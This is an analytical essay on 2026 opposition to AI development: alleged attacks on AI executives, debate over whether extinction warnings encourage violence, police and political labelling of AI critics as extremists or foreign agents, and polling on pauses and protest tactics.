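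Platformer similarly argues that people who think they can rein in AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence, yet OpenAI had lobbied against a California safety bill and for a weaker European Union AI Act. Wright adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $50 million to a political fund that opposes AI regulation. Wright sees no reason to think Yudkowsky's arguments explain the attack better than the perception that powerful people were denying those arguments a fair hearing. Both this explanation and the accusation Wright is answering are speculation, and nobody has shown that Moreno-Gama knew about Brockman's donation. OpenAI has since changed its public position. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called in September for mandatory national safety requirements, which makes lawful change look less hopeless than it did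 in April.

Of the steps toward violence, the decision to attack is the hardest to explain by ideas. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko (2017) argue that researchers should treat radical opinion and radical action separately, because the great majority of people with extreme opinions never act on them and some people who commit political violence did not start with extreme opinions. Paul Gill and colleagues (2014) examined 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe. About a third had a history of mental illness or personality disorder, and in most cases other people knew about the attacker's grievance, ideology or intention beforehand.

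If the allegations are true, Moreno-Gama fits that description. His lawyer says he was acutely psychotic, and reporters heard him talk about violence more than two months before the attack. Mills (2026) recalls in *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman* that his podcast team approached Moreno-Gama because he had asked on Stop AI's forum about discussing violence, and then interviewed him in January. He made his remark about Luigi Mangione in reply to one of the team's reporters. Fear of AI may have given him a target, but his model for political violence was unrelated to AI.

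Kirchner's belief in extinction cannot by itself explain why he allegedly changed in November 2025. He was already talking about dying for the cause in October 2024, and for the next year he sat in front of doors and waited for the police. The argument within Stop AI, his approaching trial and his state of mind are all possible reasons for the change, and the assault he is accused of was over money.

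### Why two cases cannot give a rate

Kirchner and Moreno-Gama are widely known because something alarming happened, while people who heard the same warnings and went on with their lives do not make the news. Almost any belief would seem dangerous if judged only by the alarming cases.

The rate of violence also depends on which group is counted. PauseAI's server has more than 2,000 members, so one alleged attacker among them is a rate of less than one in 2,000. If 20 million people have heard the warning of extinction from any source, one attacker among them is a rate of one in 20 million. Neither rate measures the effect of the warning, because that would require knowing how many similar people would have become violent without hearing it.

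The numerator is also uncertain. Kirchner is not known to have attacked anyone at an AI company, so counting both men favors the claim that warnings encourage violence. Even with both counted, if such cases arise independently at a steady rate, two cases in a period are statistically compatible with a long-run average of about 0.24 to 7.2 per period, a thirtyfold range. With only one case, the range is about 0.03 to 5.6.

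Most of the other cases critics can cite concern something other than extinction. elDiarioAR's *El avance sin control de la IA dispara el extremismo antitecnológico* ("The unchecked advance of AI triggers anti-technology extremism") mentions an Italian influencer accused of planning attacks inspired by Kaczynski. It also mentions two self-described ecofascists who carried out a deadly attack on a San Diego mosque and listed AI-generated junk among their complaints. The Indianapolis gunman left a note about data centres. The Dossier counted the shooting near Altman's home as a second attempt to target him, but Mowshowitz quotes a Fox News report in which OpenAI said the shooting had no connection to Altman.

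The Zizian cult is a better example for the critics, since Abrams writes that its leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence to stop it. Yet the people the group is accused of killing included a landlord and a border guard, not AI developers. Mowshowitz also notes that threats and violence against public figures have risen across American politics, against both parties, and thinks this rise needs an explanation other than AI. Attacks on AI executives would have to increase more than this before anyone could attribute the increase to warnings of extinction.

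### Cause, blame and truth

Commentators often conflate the claims that extinction warnings cause violence, that the people who give them are morally responsible for it, and that the warnings are false. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. Writing in Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt conflates them when she describes the discourse as both dangerous and misleading.

Wright thinks speakers are not morally responsible when other people react to their words by doing things the speakers neither support nor meant to encourage, and that holding them legally responsible would threaten liberal democracy. American law is largely consistent with his view. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of law-breaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. But Wright also thinks it healthy to ask which kinds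 of speech make violence more likely, so that conscientious people can choose their words better.

His rule about moral responsibility is too generous. Someone who knows that a phrase excites violent people, and could make the same point without it, is at least careless to keep using it. This is a good reason to judge Reichstadter's remark about bullets more harshly than a plain statement that AI could kill everyone, since all the remark adds to the warning is the suggestion that certain people deserve to die.

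Mowshowitz holds his own side to a similar standard. He wants them to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if they think it's true. Tausch and colleagues' findings about contempt give him some support. They are also relevant to PauseAI's break with PauseAI US over attacks on people's character. The worry that such attacks make violence easier to accept has better grounds than the claim that they are violence, which may be absurd.

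Moreno-Gama's firebombing is not evidence for or against the warning that AI could cause human extinction. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, accuses a documentary of giving weight to "baseless claims", and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, regards extinction as a story that the industry has imposed on the public. The psychologist Steven Pinker has given reasons to think AI may not be so dangerous, and Alexander (2026) replied to them in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

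However, whether a warning is true does affect how much blame the person who gave it deserves for violence that follows. If an engineer warned a town that its dam might burst and a resident then attacked the dam's owner, most people would want to know whether the dam was unsafe before criticising the engineer, because people could also have been hurt if the engineer had said nothing. If the danger of extinction is real, a small increase in the risk of violence is a reason to word the warning carefully, but not to withhold it. Even a small increase is unjustified if the danger is imaginary.

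### What would settle the causal claim

Evidence from Moreno-Gama's prosecution, such as his messages, browsing history and earlier writing, might show whether he was interested in violence before he feared AI, and whether he learned the fear from protesters, executives or someone else. Mowshowitz points out that nobody yet knows how much the language on PauseAI's server influenced him and how much his existing views drew him to the server. Psychiatric evidence would also matter, because if he fell ill before he became interested in AI, the claim that extinction warnings encourage violence would lose its best example.

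To test whether warnings of extinction generally encourage violence, researchers could follow new members of AI forums and other political forums for several years. They could check whether interest in violence grows faster among those who read more about extinction, after adjusting for what members believed when they joined. They could use the same data to test Sizemore's argument by comparing members who go to protests with similar members who only read and post. Because people choose whether to attend, even a large difference might not be caused by attending.

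Experiments would deal with that problem. A researcher could randomly assign people to read a warning of extinction, the same warning with a lawful way to help, a warning about job losses, or something unrelated, and then ask about support for violence. In similar survey experiments on political language, Nathan Kalmoe (2014) found that mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause, increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. A similar result for extinction warnings would make Weiss-Blatt's charge much more credible, although expressing support for violence in a survey is very different from carrying out an attack.

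Coxon's resignation in September 2026 offers a rough test outside the laboratory, because the warning suddenly reached far more people. If such warnings have a large effect, credible threats against AI companies should have risen more in the following months than threats against other prominent businesses. The companies' security teams and the police probably have the figures. They would need to count threats the same way before and after September, since worried companies are likely to report more of them.

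## How governments and companies label opponents of AI

Police and AI companies look for threats from people who hate AI. When an analyst names such a threat in an intelligence report, the name can spread to other agencies and reporters, and it can seem to include people who have never threatened anyone. This happened in 2026 with the phrase "anti-tech violent extremism". In the same year, politicians suggested that opponents of AI were serving China, and a news site reported that Anthropic was building a system to track activists.

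### Anti-tech violent extremism

On 26 May 2026, WIRED published a report by Daniel Boguslaw on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* quotes one from New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau, whose analysts predicted that AI might fuel large protests over the next five years "that devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED could not find the phrase in any public report on domestic extremism by the FBI or Homeland Security, so the category is probably new.

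Read literally, the category covers only violence, but analysts applied it to much more. The New York bureau discussed the arrest and trial of Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of the Zizian cult. Several fusion centres monitored town halls and budget committee meetings where residents complained about data centres. According to Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026), an intelligence centre in Northern Virginia listed "observation" and "photography" of data centres as suspicious activities. According to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*, critics objected that some reports also treated going to a demonstration as suspicious.

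Photographing a data centre gives police very little reason to suspect someone, because nearly everyone who does it is harmless. A person planning an attack might photograph the building first, but so might a reporter or a resident preparing for a zoning meeting. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told WIRED that reports of suspicious activity are unreliable for this sort of reason and let officers "see what they want to see in the facts". He expects the new label to bring more surveillance of people who oppose the industry lawfully.

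Private firms supply some of the material. The New American's *Feds Targeting "Anti-Tech Extremism" as AI Backlash Spreads* reports that SITE, which sells intelligence to police, issued bulletins in January 2025 about a "neo-Luddite" chat server where one user had called for attacks on technology executives and power plants. SITE's founder, Rita Katz, said that even trolling can be informative when it comes from communities linked to real harm. Reynolds replied that such firms try to extract meaning from anonymous posts full of slang and in-jokes. Both have a point, because a call to attack a power plant deserves scrutiny, but the server's other users did not write it.

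### The Philadelphia bulletin

Analysts at the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department, thought that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking data centres in the region. They wrote this in a bulletin, apparently on 4 December 2025, and sent it to police agencies across the country. Sledge and Biddle (2026) published the bulletin on The Intercept in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*.

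Philadelphia police had "medium confidence" in the threat to data centres but acknowledged they knew of no specific plan. Some of their evidence was alarming. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026) reports that users of a local anti-capitalist blog and other sites had talked about burning down data centres or visiting them with explosives. Other evidence was flimsy, including a Facebook meme and references to the war against thinking machines in *Dune*.

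Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, took his username from the same war in *Dune*. One day before the bulletin's date, he wrote on PauseAI's server that it was "time to actually act". The Philadelphia analysts would have had difficulty finding him through *Dune* references, because a search would also have turned up many harmless science fiction readers, and they were looking for local threats while he lived near Houston.

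The bulletin's weakest step is listing "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly, so by this reasoning a noisy but lawful march makes an attack look more likely. A PauseAI protest in Philadelphia could raise the assessed danger there, even though the group bans violence and law-breaking.

A police spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, said such assessments are meant to keep officers informed, "not to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". He said officers at the centre routinely analyse public information to identify threats, but he would not discuss the bulletin or say whether they were still watching posts about data centres. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in the city, called the bulletin an attempt to "demonize community opposition".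 Gripp is right that an assessment is not a charge, but it can still do damage, because an officer who has read it may arrive at a planning meeting expecting extremists.

Sledge and Biddle recall that fusion centres had earlier issued similar warnings about Black Lives Matter and opponents of oil pipelines. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included anti-fracking activists. More recently, 404 Media's *The Government Is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* described bulletins about people who campaign against Flock's licence plate cameras. Some of the bulletins included instructions for police to patrol more heavily around the cameras.

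*Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), a brief from the Soufan Center, a security research group, surveyed online posts and found that a small but growing number were violent. Sabotage of data centres was the most common threat, and some of the worst language was aimed at local decisions about where to build them. The brief gives no counts, so the growth is hard to judge. It also says that the man accused of attacking Altman's home "regularly posted" on PauseAI's server, but PauseAI counted 34 messages from him in about two years.

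Mauro Lubrano distinguishes violent opponents of technology from people who want regulation. An agency that applied this distinction could investigate the post about explosives and stay away from the budget meeting.

### The presidential memorandum

Several reporters connected the documents to NSPM-7, a memorandum President Trump signed on 25 September 2025, soon after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The memorandum, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025), sets out a national strategy for investigating and prosecuting political violence. According to Gizmodo, it focuses on groups tied to views such as "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism".

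Opposition to AI is not on that list, but many people who object to data centres also complain about corporate greed, which an investigator could call anti-capitalism. ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) argues that the memorandum in effect adds nonprofits, their donors and activists to the president's list of internal enemies. The memorandum has limited legal force because a president cannot create a crime by memorandum, and federal law defines domestic terrorism without making it an offence in itself. A president can still tell investigators where to focus.

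The memorandum cannot be the only source of the label, because SITE was circulating its bulletins eight months earlier. It probably matters more for future policing, because police who already have a category for anti-technology violence now have a reason to apply it broadly.

The FBI told WIRED and Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence or other criminal activity that breaks federal law or threatens national security. It declined to comment further, and Homeland Security did not reply. The FBI's answer fits the narrow meaning of the category but doesn't explain why fusion centres were following residents to town halls.

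### How the label spread

Within two days, the phrase had lost most of its qualifiers. The OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026), a page that collects news about AI risks, lists a Crypto Briefing article with a headline about an intelligence bureau warning of anti-tech violent extremism "amid AI fears". The betting site Polymarket then announced that the FBI was warning of rising "anti-tech extremism". This dropped the word "violent" and attributed a New York bureau's warning to the FBI, whose only public comment had been the brief statement about whom it investigates.

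IBTimes UK's *Secret Docs Reveal Trump Admin Zeroes in on Data Centers and AI Critics* went further and said the administration "brands" AI's critics as extremists. The article also claimed that "we recently obtained" the documents, but WIRED had obtained them. Android Authority's headline raised the possibility of a watchlist, although the article described a list of suspicious activities, not names.

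Most of these writers disliked the label and wanted to warn readers about it. In doing so, they told a large audience that the government regards critics of AI as extremists, which no one has shown. People who opposed the label did much to broaden it from an analyst's term for violent people to a term for anyone who objects to AI.

No one describing the documents seems to have reported that they name PauseAI or Stop AI. Readers could still see both groups as anti-tech extremists, because anyone who has heard the term can connect it to a protest outside OpenAI without being prompted.

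### The claim that opposition serves China

The accusation of foreign influence began in Congress. In June 2026 Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the FBI and the White House to ask for a briefing on foreign campaigns to block American data centres. Days later Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the Justice Department to ask for a full investigation. Klippenstein (2026) reproduced both letters in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*.

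Trump wrote on 14 September that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He warned "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. In another post, he described people who say that AI will destroy the world or that data centres are bad for their neighbourhood as revolutionaries for an evil cause. In a third, he attributed the "outburst" to America's lead over other countries.

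Cotton mainly cited Neville Roy Singham, an American technology businessman who lives in Shanghai and funds a network of left-wing nonprofits in the United States. Cotton said that these groups had spent years producing material against American AI infrastructure and that the Chinese government was their "ultimate paymaster". If he is right about the money, that is a good reason to investigate the groups, but it doesn't show that their material persuaded many people. Cotton himself complained that nobody in the network had been charged as a foreign agent.

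The evidence that the opposition is home-grown is stronger. The Soufan Center cites a count by Data Center Watch, a research firm, which found hundreds of local groups active in 42 states by the end of 2025. The groups complain about electricity bills, water and noise, which people can learn about by living near a data centre or talking to someone who does. According to the headline of *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026), Republicans head 55% of the opposition, which would make them unlikely agents of the Chinese Communist Party. Residents have also protested against data centres in Malaysia, Spain and Chile, so America's lead over its rivals cannot be the only reason for the anger.

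Foreign propagandists could still be amplifying a grievance that they did not create. Finding their posts would show that they had tried. To show that the posts had an effect, an investigator would need evidence that people changed their minds or joined a campaign because of them.

Trump's posts also treat opponents of local data centres and campaigners for an AI pause as one group, though they want different things. Residents who block a local data centre may slow American companies without slowing Chinese ones. PauseAI wants a treaty that binds every country, and Stop the AI Race asks each company to pause only if its rivals do. China would gain from a pause that it did not have to join, and a critic could reasonably doubt that it would keep its side of a treaty. Those are reasons to question whether the plan would work, but they are not evidence about whom the protesters work for.

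Some people who made the accusation had interests of their own. Klippenstein lists Kevin O'Leary, an investor behind a planned $100 billion data centre in Utah, among several figures close to Trump who had promoted the same claim. Another was David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, who complained in July that banning new data centres would make America lose the race to China.

### What the law on foreign agents requires

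On 16 September, two days after Trump's first post, the Justice Department published a notice about foreign agents. The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents* quotes it at length. The department said that anyone who acts in the United States as an agent of a foreign power may have to register or notify the government, and that acting as an agent can include taking part in demonstrations meant to advance that power's goals. It said the maximum penalty is five years in prison. It also promised not to interfere with anyone's constitutional right to free speech.

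The notice made no new law. It concerned two old ones, which the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) explains:

| | Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) | Section 951 of the federal criminal code |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the agent acts for | A foreign government, party, company, organisation or individual | A foreign government or official |
| Typical conduct | Political or publicity work | Secret work that resembles spying |
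| Duty | Register and disclose the activity | Notify the Attorney General first |

Both laws depend on a relationship with someone abroad. Under FARA, an agent is someone who acts at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal, according to Mondaq's *FARA's Future*. An American who marches against a data centre on her own initiative does not have to register, even if the Chinese government welcomes her protest. Klippenstein missed this when he wrote that anyone furthering a foreign power's goals in public must notify the government. Criminal penalties under FARA also require a wilful violation, as the Justice Department's *FARA Index and Act* shows.

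The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) is also broader than the talk of China suggests, because the foreign principal need not be a government. PauseAI began in the Netherlands, and an American volunteer who lobbied Congress at the international body's request might need legal advice on FARA. The risk is probably small. A federal appeals court wrote in 1982 that a "request" under the act falls somewhere between a command and a plea, which suggests that a general appeal for supporters to march would not count. PauseAI US also has its own leaders and sets its own plans, which reduces the risk.

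The notice does not mention AI, but its timing and its reference to demonstrations make a link to Trump's posts plausible. Two lawyers, Izant and Turgeon, called the notice unusual in the title of their October article, *DOJ's Unusual Warning Puts Protests In FARA Crosshairs* (2026). In February 2025 the department said it would limit criminal cases to conduct resembling traditional espionage, but Wiley thinks the notice may signal more enforcement. NSPM-7 also suggests more enforcement. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) notes that NSPM-7 directs the FBI's terrorism task forces to pursue foreign-agent charges against nonprofits and others that support what the administration regards as domestic terrorism.

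Most protesters face little legal risk, but they may not know that. The Justice Department advised people who were unsure to contact its FARA unit or hire a lawyer, and a small volunteer group is unlikely to do either.

### Monitoring by companies

OpenAI's Chris Lehane criticised "doomers" in public, where they could answer him, but people whom a company monitors may never find out. On 10 September 2026, Cybernews published Krištopaitytė's *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (2026). This remains a news site's allegation, since neither a document describing the system nor a reply from Anthropic seems to be public. It gives no firm basis for saying what the system would collect or whether it exists as the headline describes it.

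"Track" could mean several things. A security team might read public announcements to learn when a march will reach the building, as almost any company would. It might keep a file on a person who has threatened staff. Stop AI itself warned the companies' security teams about Sam Kirchner, presumably wanting them to record his name. A database of people who have lawfully criticised Anthropic would be far more troubling, particularly if the company kept it indefinitely or passed it to the police. Readers can't judge the report without knowing which of these Anthropic meant.

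Boguslaw (2026) reported in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that industry groups had spent months asking the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that dams, nuclear plants and hospitals already have. The designation would make it easier for AI companies and federal agencies to exchange information about Americans. His unnamed sources said the main effect would be more surveillance of individual critics.

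That may be right, but the document he cites is poor evidence of such a motive. The report, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for the designation because nearly every other critical sector now relies on AI. The organisation is better known for lobbying for AI regulation than for defending the industry from its critics. Data centres also have real enemies, including foreign hackers, and their owners could want protection from them without caring about protesters. The worry about surveillance holds whatever the motive, because agencies could pass on information about protesters through a channel built for information about hackers.

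Boguslaw also wrote the WIRED report and was the first to publish several of the bulletins about Flock's critics. Much of what the public knows about how officials see opponents of technology depends on one reporter and the documents he has obtained.

### Whether labels deter lawful protest

Nobody seems to have tested whether calling people anti-tech extremists or agents of China keeps them away from AI protests. The closest evidence comes from research on surveillance. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism dropped suddenly after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American internet surveillance in June 2013. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and the readers had little reason to expect trouble. If publicity about surveillance deterred them, it could plausibly deter people from joining a march, where a camera might record their faces.

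Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) tested the effect on speech more directly. In an online experiment, she reminded some participants that the government monitors the internet, and then asked how willing they would be to discuss American air strikes on Facebook. The reminder made people less willing to speak when they thought others disagreed with them, mainly if they also considered the surveillance justified. Critics of AI may be less affected than this suggests, since many Americans share their worries, though fewer agree with those who want to ban the technology altogether.

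Surveillance may harm activist organisations as much as individual activists. Amory Starr, Luis Fernandez and colleagues (2008) interviewed members of American social justice groups that believed they were under surveillance. The interviewees described people drifting away, allies keeping their distance and meetings taken up with suspicion of newcomers. They had reason to resent the police, and the study cannot show how the groups would have fared without surveillance. Such problems would still be serious for PauseAI, which depends on strangers signing up online.

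Repression can also increase dissent. Christian Davenport's 2007 review of research on state repression found that dissent sometimes fell and sometimes grew in response. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose in the autumn of 2026, so Trump's posts did not obviously deter people. But Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in the same month could easily have raised sign-ups enough to hide a modest deterrent effect.

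A label probably doesn't deter everyone equally. Wynd Kaufmyn was prepared to go to jail, so the word "extremist" in a police bulletin is unlikely to have stopped her from protesting. It is more likely to worry a civil servant with a security clearance or a foreign student on a visa, who might otherwise have joined a legal march. If such people stay away, the remaining protesters will on average be more willing to break the law, and the movement will look more extreme. In surveys by Nicole Tausch and colleagues, people who thought ordinary political action could work were less inclined to support violence. Officials could weaken that belief by making lawful protest seem dangerous or pointless.

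## What the public thinks of the demands and of the tactics

In 2026, police bulletins and presidential posts treated opponents of AI as a suspect fringe, but polls from that year show that most Americans share at least some of their worries. People can want AI companies to slow down and still be angry at protesters who block the companies' doors, or admire a hunger striker's courage and still think his demand is absurd. Pollsters have asked a lot about the protesters' demands and a little about protest tactics in general, but no published poll seems to have asked about both together.

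### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Several polls on the pace of AI development came out in September and October 2026, soon after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic made extinction front-page news. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported the results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) used a survey of 2,051 adults with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered people four views of what American AI companies should do. The AP-NORC Center asked only about speed, and its findings appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

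| Poll | Date in 2026 | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | Pause development: 48%; continue: 31%; don't know: 22% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Most want development slowed; "very few" want it stopped completely |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety: 30%; slow down: 47%; other answers: 23% |
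| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Too fast: 64%; about right: 27%; too slow: 8% |

Much of the difference between these results comes from the answers each poll offered. Politico's respondents had no middle option, so anyone who wanted companies to go more slowly had to choose a pause, business as usual or "don't know". When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate answer, it was easily the most popular, and only 30% chose to stop until safety could be evaluated. PauseAI can therefore claim the support of between three in ten and half of Americans, depending on whether a milder choice is available. The AP-NORC poll is less useful to the group, because the 64% who said AI is developing too fast did not have to endorse a policy and might favor different ones, such as a treaty or a tax.

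A pause has support among voters of both parties. In Politico's poll, 58% of people who voted for the Democrats in 2024 wanted one, as did 44% of those who voted for Trump. Among Trump voters, the pause had a narrow lead of four points in the same week that Trump called opposition to AI a conspiracy.

The 30% in Quinnipiac's poll chose stopping until someone can evaluate a system's safety. That is roughly PauseAI's position, which Guido Reichstadter rejected, so Stop AI would be wrong to claim their support even though the answer begins with the word "stop". The closest option to a permanent ban in any of these polls is CBS's option of stopping AI completely, which very few people chose.

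That is not surprising, given how many people use AI. In a summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 34% of Americans said they had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. Stop AI's early proposal would have outlawed AI-generated text and nearly every neural network. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would ban only superintelligence. Such a ban would let people keep their chatbots and could well be more popular, but the CBS question doesn't measure support for it.

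Some campaigners describe public opinion in a way that hides the difference between support for a pause and support for a ban. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from a consumer advocacy group, says that voters of both parties "support aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI". That sentence would be true even if a large majority supported regulation and only a tiny minority supported prohibition. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, also combined two positions when it announced results from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, which is PauseAI's position, or that nobody should ever develop it, which is Stop AI's.

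The popularity of a pause predates the protesters, so they cannot take credit for it. In the spring of 2023, before Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and found between 58% and 61% in favour, depending on the wording. Politico's lower figure of 48% doesn't show that support has fallen, because YouGov asked about a more limited measure and the two pollsters handled undecided people differently.

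The polls also leave out the hardest part of the protesters' demand, getting rival countries and companies to stop too. In the questions on pausing, as reported, pollsters did not ask what people would want if China carried on. Support would probably drop if they did, though perhaps not by much. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of people thought it highly important for the government to compete with China over AI, while about eight in ten thought it highly important to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac mentioned a possible drawback in one of its questions, and 86% still wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

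### More people share the demand than the reason

How many Americans share the protest groups' fear of extinction depends heavily on how a pollster asks.

Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) described this concern as fear, but nearly half of the 73% were only "somewhat" concerned. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll asked a stricter question, whether the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction, and 33% thought it did, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In Politico's poll, 17% believed AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, another 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

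The 17% is startling because it puts about one American in six close to Stop AI's estimate of more than 99%. But 17% of American adults is more than 40 million people, and the protests outside AI companies have drawn a few hundred at most, so most of them are probably expressing strong dislike or general gloom rather than a considered forecast that they act on.

Most people worry more about other risks. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure computers, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own, which is the main worry of PauseAI and Stop AI.

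This gives some support to Matthew Hall's decision to have Stop AI talk about surveillance and jobs as well as extinction. But a person who wants AI slowed to protect truck drivers may be satisfied with a law that does nothing about superintelligence. Still, in the AP-NORC poll, keeping AI under human control was as popular a priority as protecting workers, so the groups don't have to abandon their main concern to find an audience.

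The protesters' opponents are also unpopular. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Protesters who quote Dario Amodei or Sam Altman on the dangers of AI are therefore citing people most of the public distrusts. The quotations can still persuade, since listeners who suspect an executive of hyping his product may believe him when he admits it is dangerous.

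### Local data centres

Opposition to data centres is a separate matter. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of 1,320 citizens surveyed between 16 June and 19 July opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. In the newer survey, 44% of respondents were strongly opposed and 14% were in favour. Majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) were opposed.

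Over the same months, views of AI itself barely changed. In the summer, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, compared with 42% in the spring, a difference too small to mean anything. If growing fear of AI had driven the opposition to data centres, the share expecting a negative effect should have risen. The figures by AI use are also evidence against that explanation. Heavy users were much less gloomy than non-users about AI's effect on the country, but they were nearly as likely to oppose a local data centre (60% compared with 64%).

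Pause campaigners can't count all of the 61% as supporters, because many of them like AI and would rather the building went somewhere else. The figures are a bigger problem for politicians who blame the opposition on China, because these politicians would have to explain how a foreign campaign turned people against local buildings without making them more hostile to AI.

### Which tactics Americans accept

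The best recent evidence on tactics is YouGov's *Protests* (2026), a survey of 1,140 adult citizens between 30 April and 5 May with a margin of error of four points. YouGov asked whether each of 26 forms of protest was always acceptable, usually acceptable, usually unacceptable or always unacceptable. The questions didn't mention AI or any other cause. The table adds the two "acceptable" answers together and does the same for the two "unacceptable" answers. The party columns show the share of each party's supporters who found the tactic acceptable.

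| Form of protest | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attending a march or rally | 82% | 7% | 94% | 78% | 78% |
| Participating in a sit-in | 67% | 18% | 83% | 66% | 54% |
| Interrupting a political figure's speech | 29% | 57% | 49% | 24% | 15% |
| Locking yourself to structures | 18% | 64% | 29% | 18% | 9% |
| Blocking traffic | 12% | 78% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
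| Threatening physical violence against political figures | 5% | 86% | 6% | 5% | 6% |

PauseAI's usual tactics are among the most widely accepted forms of protest. For example, 79% of the public accept symbolic clothing or accessories, a category that includes the balloons and pink vests in Bellevue.

Public opinion of Stop AI's tactics is harder to gauge because it depends heavily on which tactic people think the group used. Among Americans, 67% accept sit-ins, but only 18% accept protesters locking themselves to something. A listener who believed the mistaken radio report that three members had chained themselves to the doors at the February 2025 protest outside OpenAI would be judging the less accepted tactic.

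But 67% is probably too high for what Wynd Kaufmyn did. YouGov didn't ask about chaining somebody else's door shut, which most people would presumably like less than an ordinary sit-in. The term "sit-in" is also associated with the lunch counter protests of the civil rights movement, and the question doesn't mention trespassing, police warnings or employees who can't get to their desks. The students who occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington building came closer to the usual idea of a sit-in, though they too refused to leave.

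People do not seem to judge tactics mainly by whether they are legal. Only 20% find burning an American flag acceptable, although it is constitutionally protected, while two-thirds accept sit-ins, which often involve trespassing. In YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), a separate survey of 1,115 citizens in the last days of April, 48% said that citizens are never justified in breaking the law to hold their government accountable, and 29% said that they sometimes are. If both samples represent the same public, at least 15% of Americans reject all such law-breaking but accept sit-ins. They may be imagining sit-ins that the property owner doesn't object to, or they may not think of a sit-in as a crime.

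Interference with strangers seems to bother people more. Blocking traffic is less popular than locking oneself to a structure, and it inconveniences drivers who have no connection with the dispute. This would favour Stop AI's choice of target, since a blockade of OpenAI's door mainly affects OpenAI. But interference can't be the whole explanation, because most people also disapprove of protesters locking themselves to a railing, which may inconvenience nobody except the police. People may see it as a sign of fanaticism.

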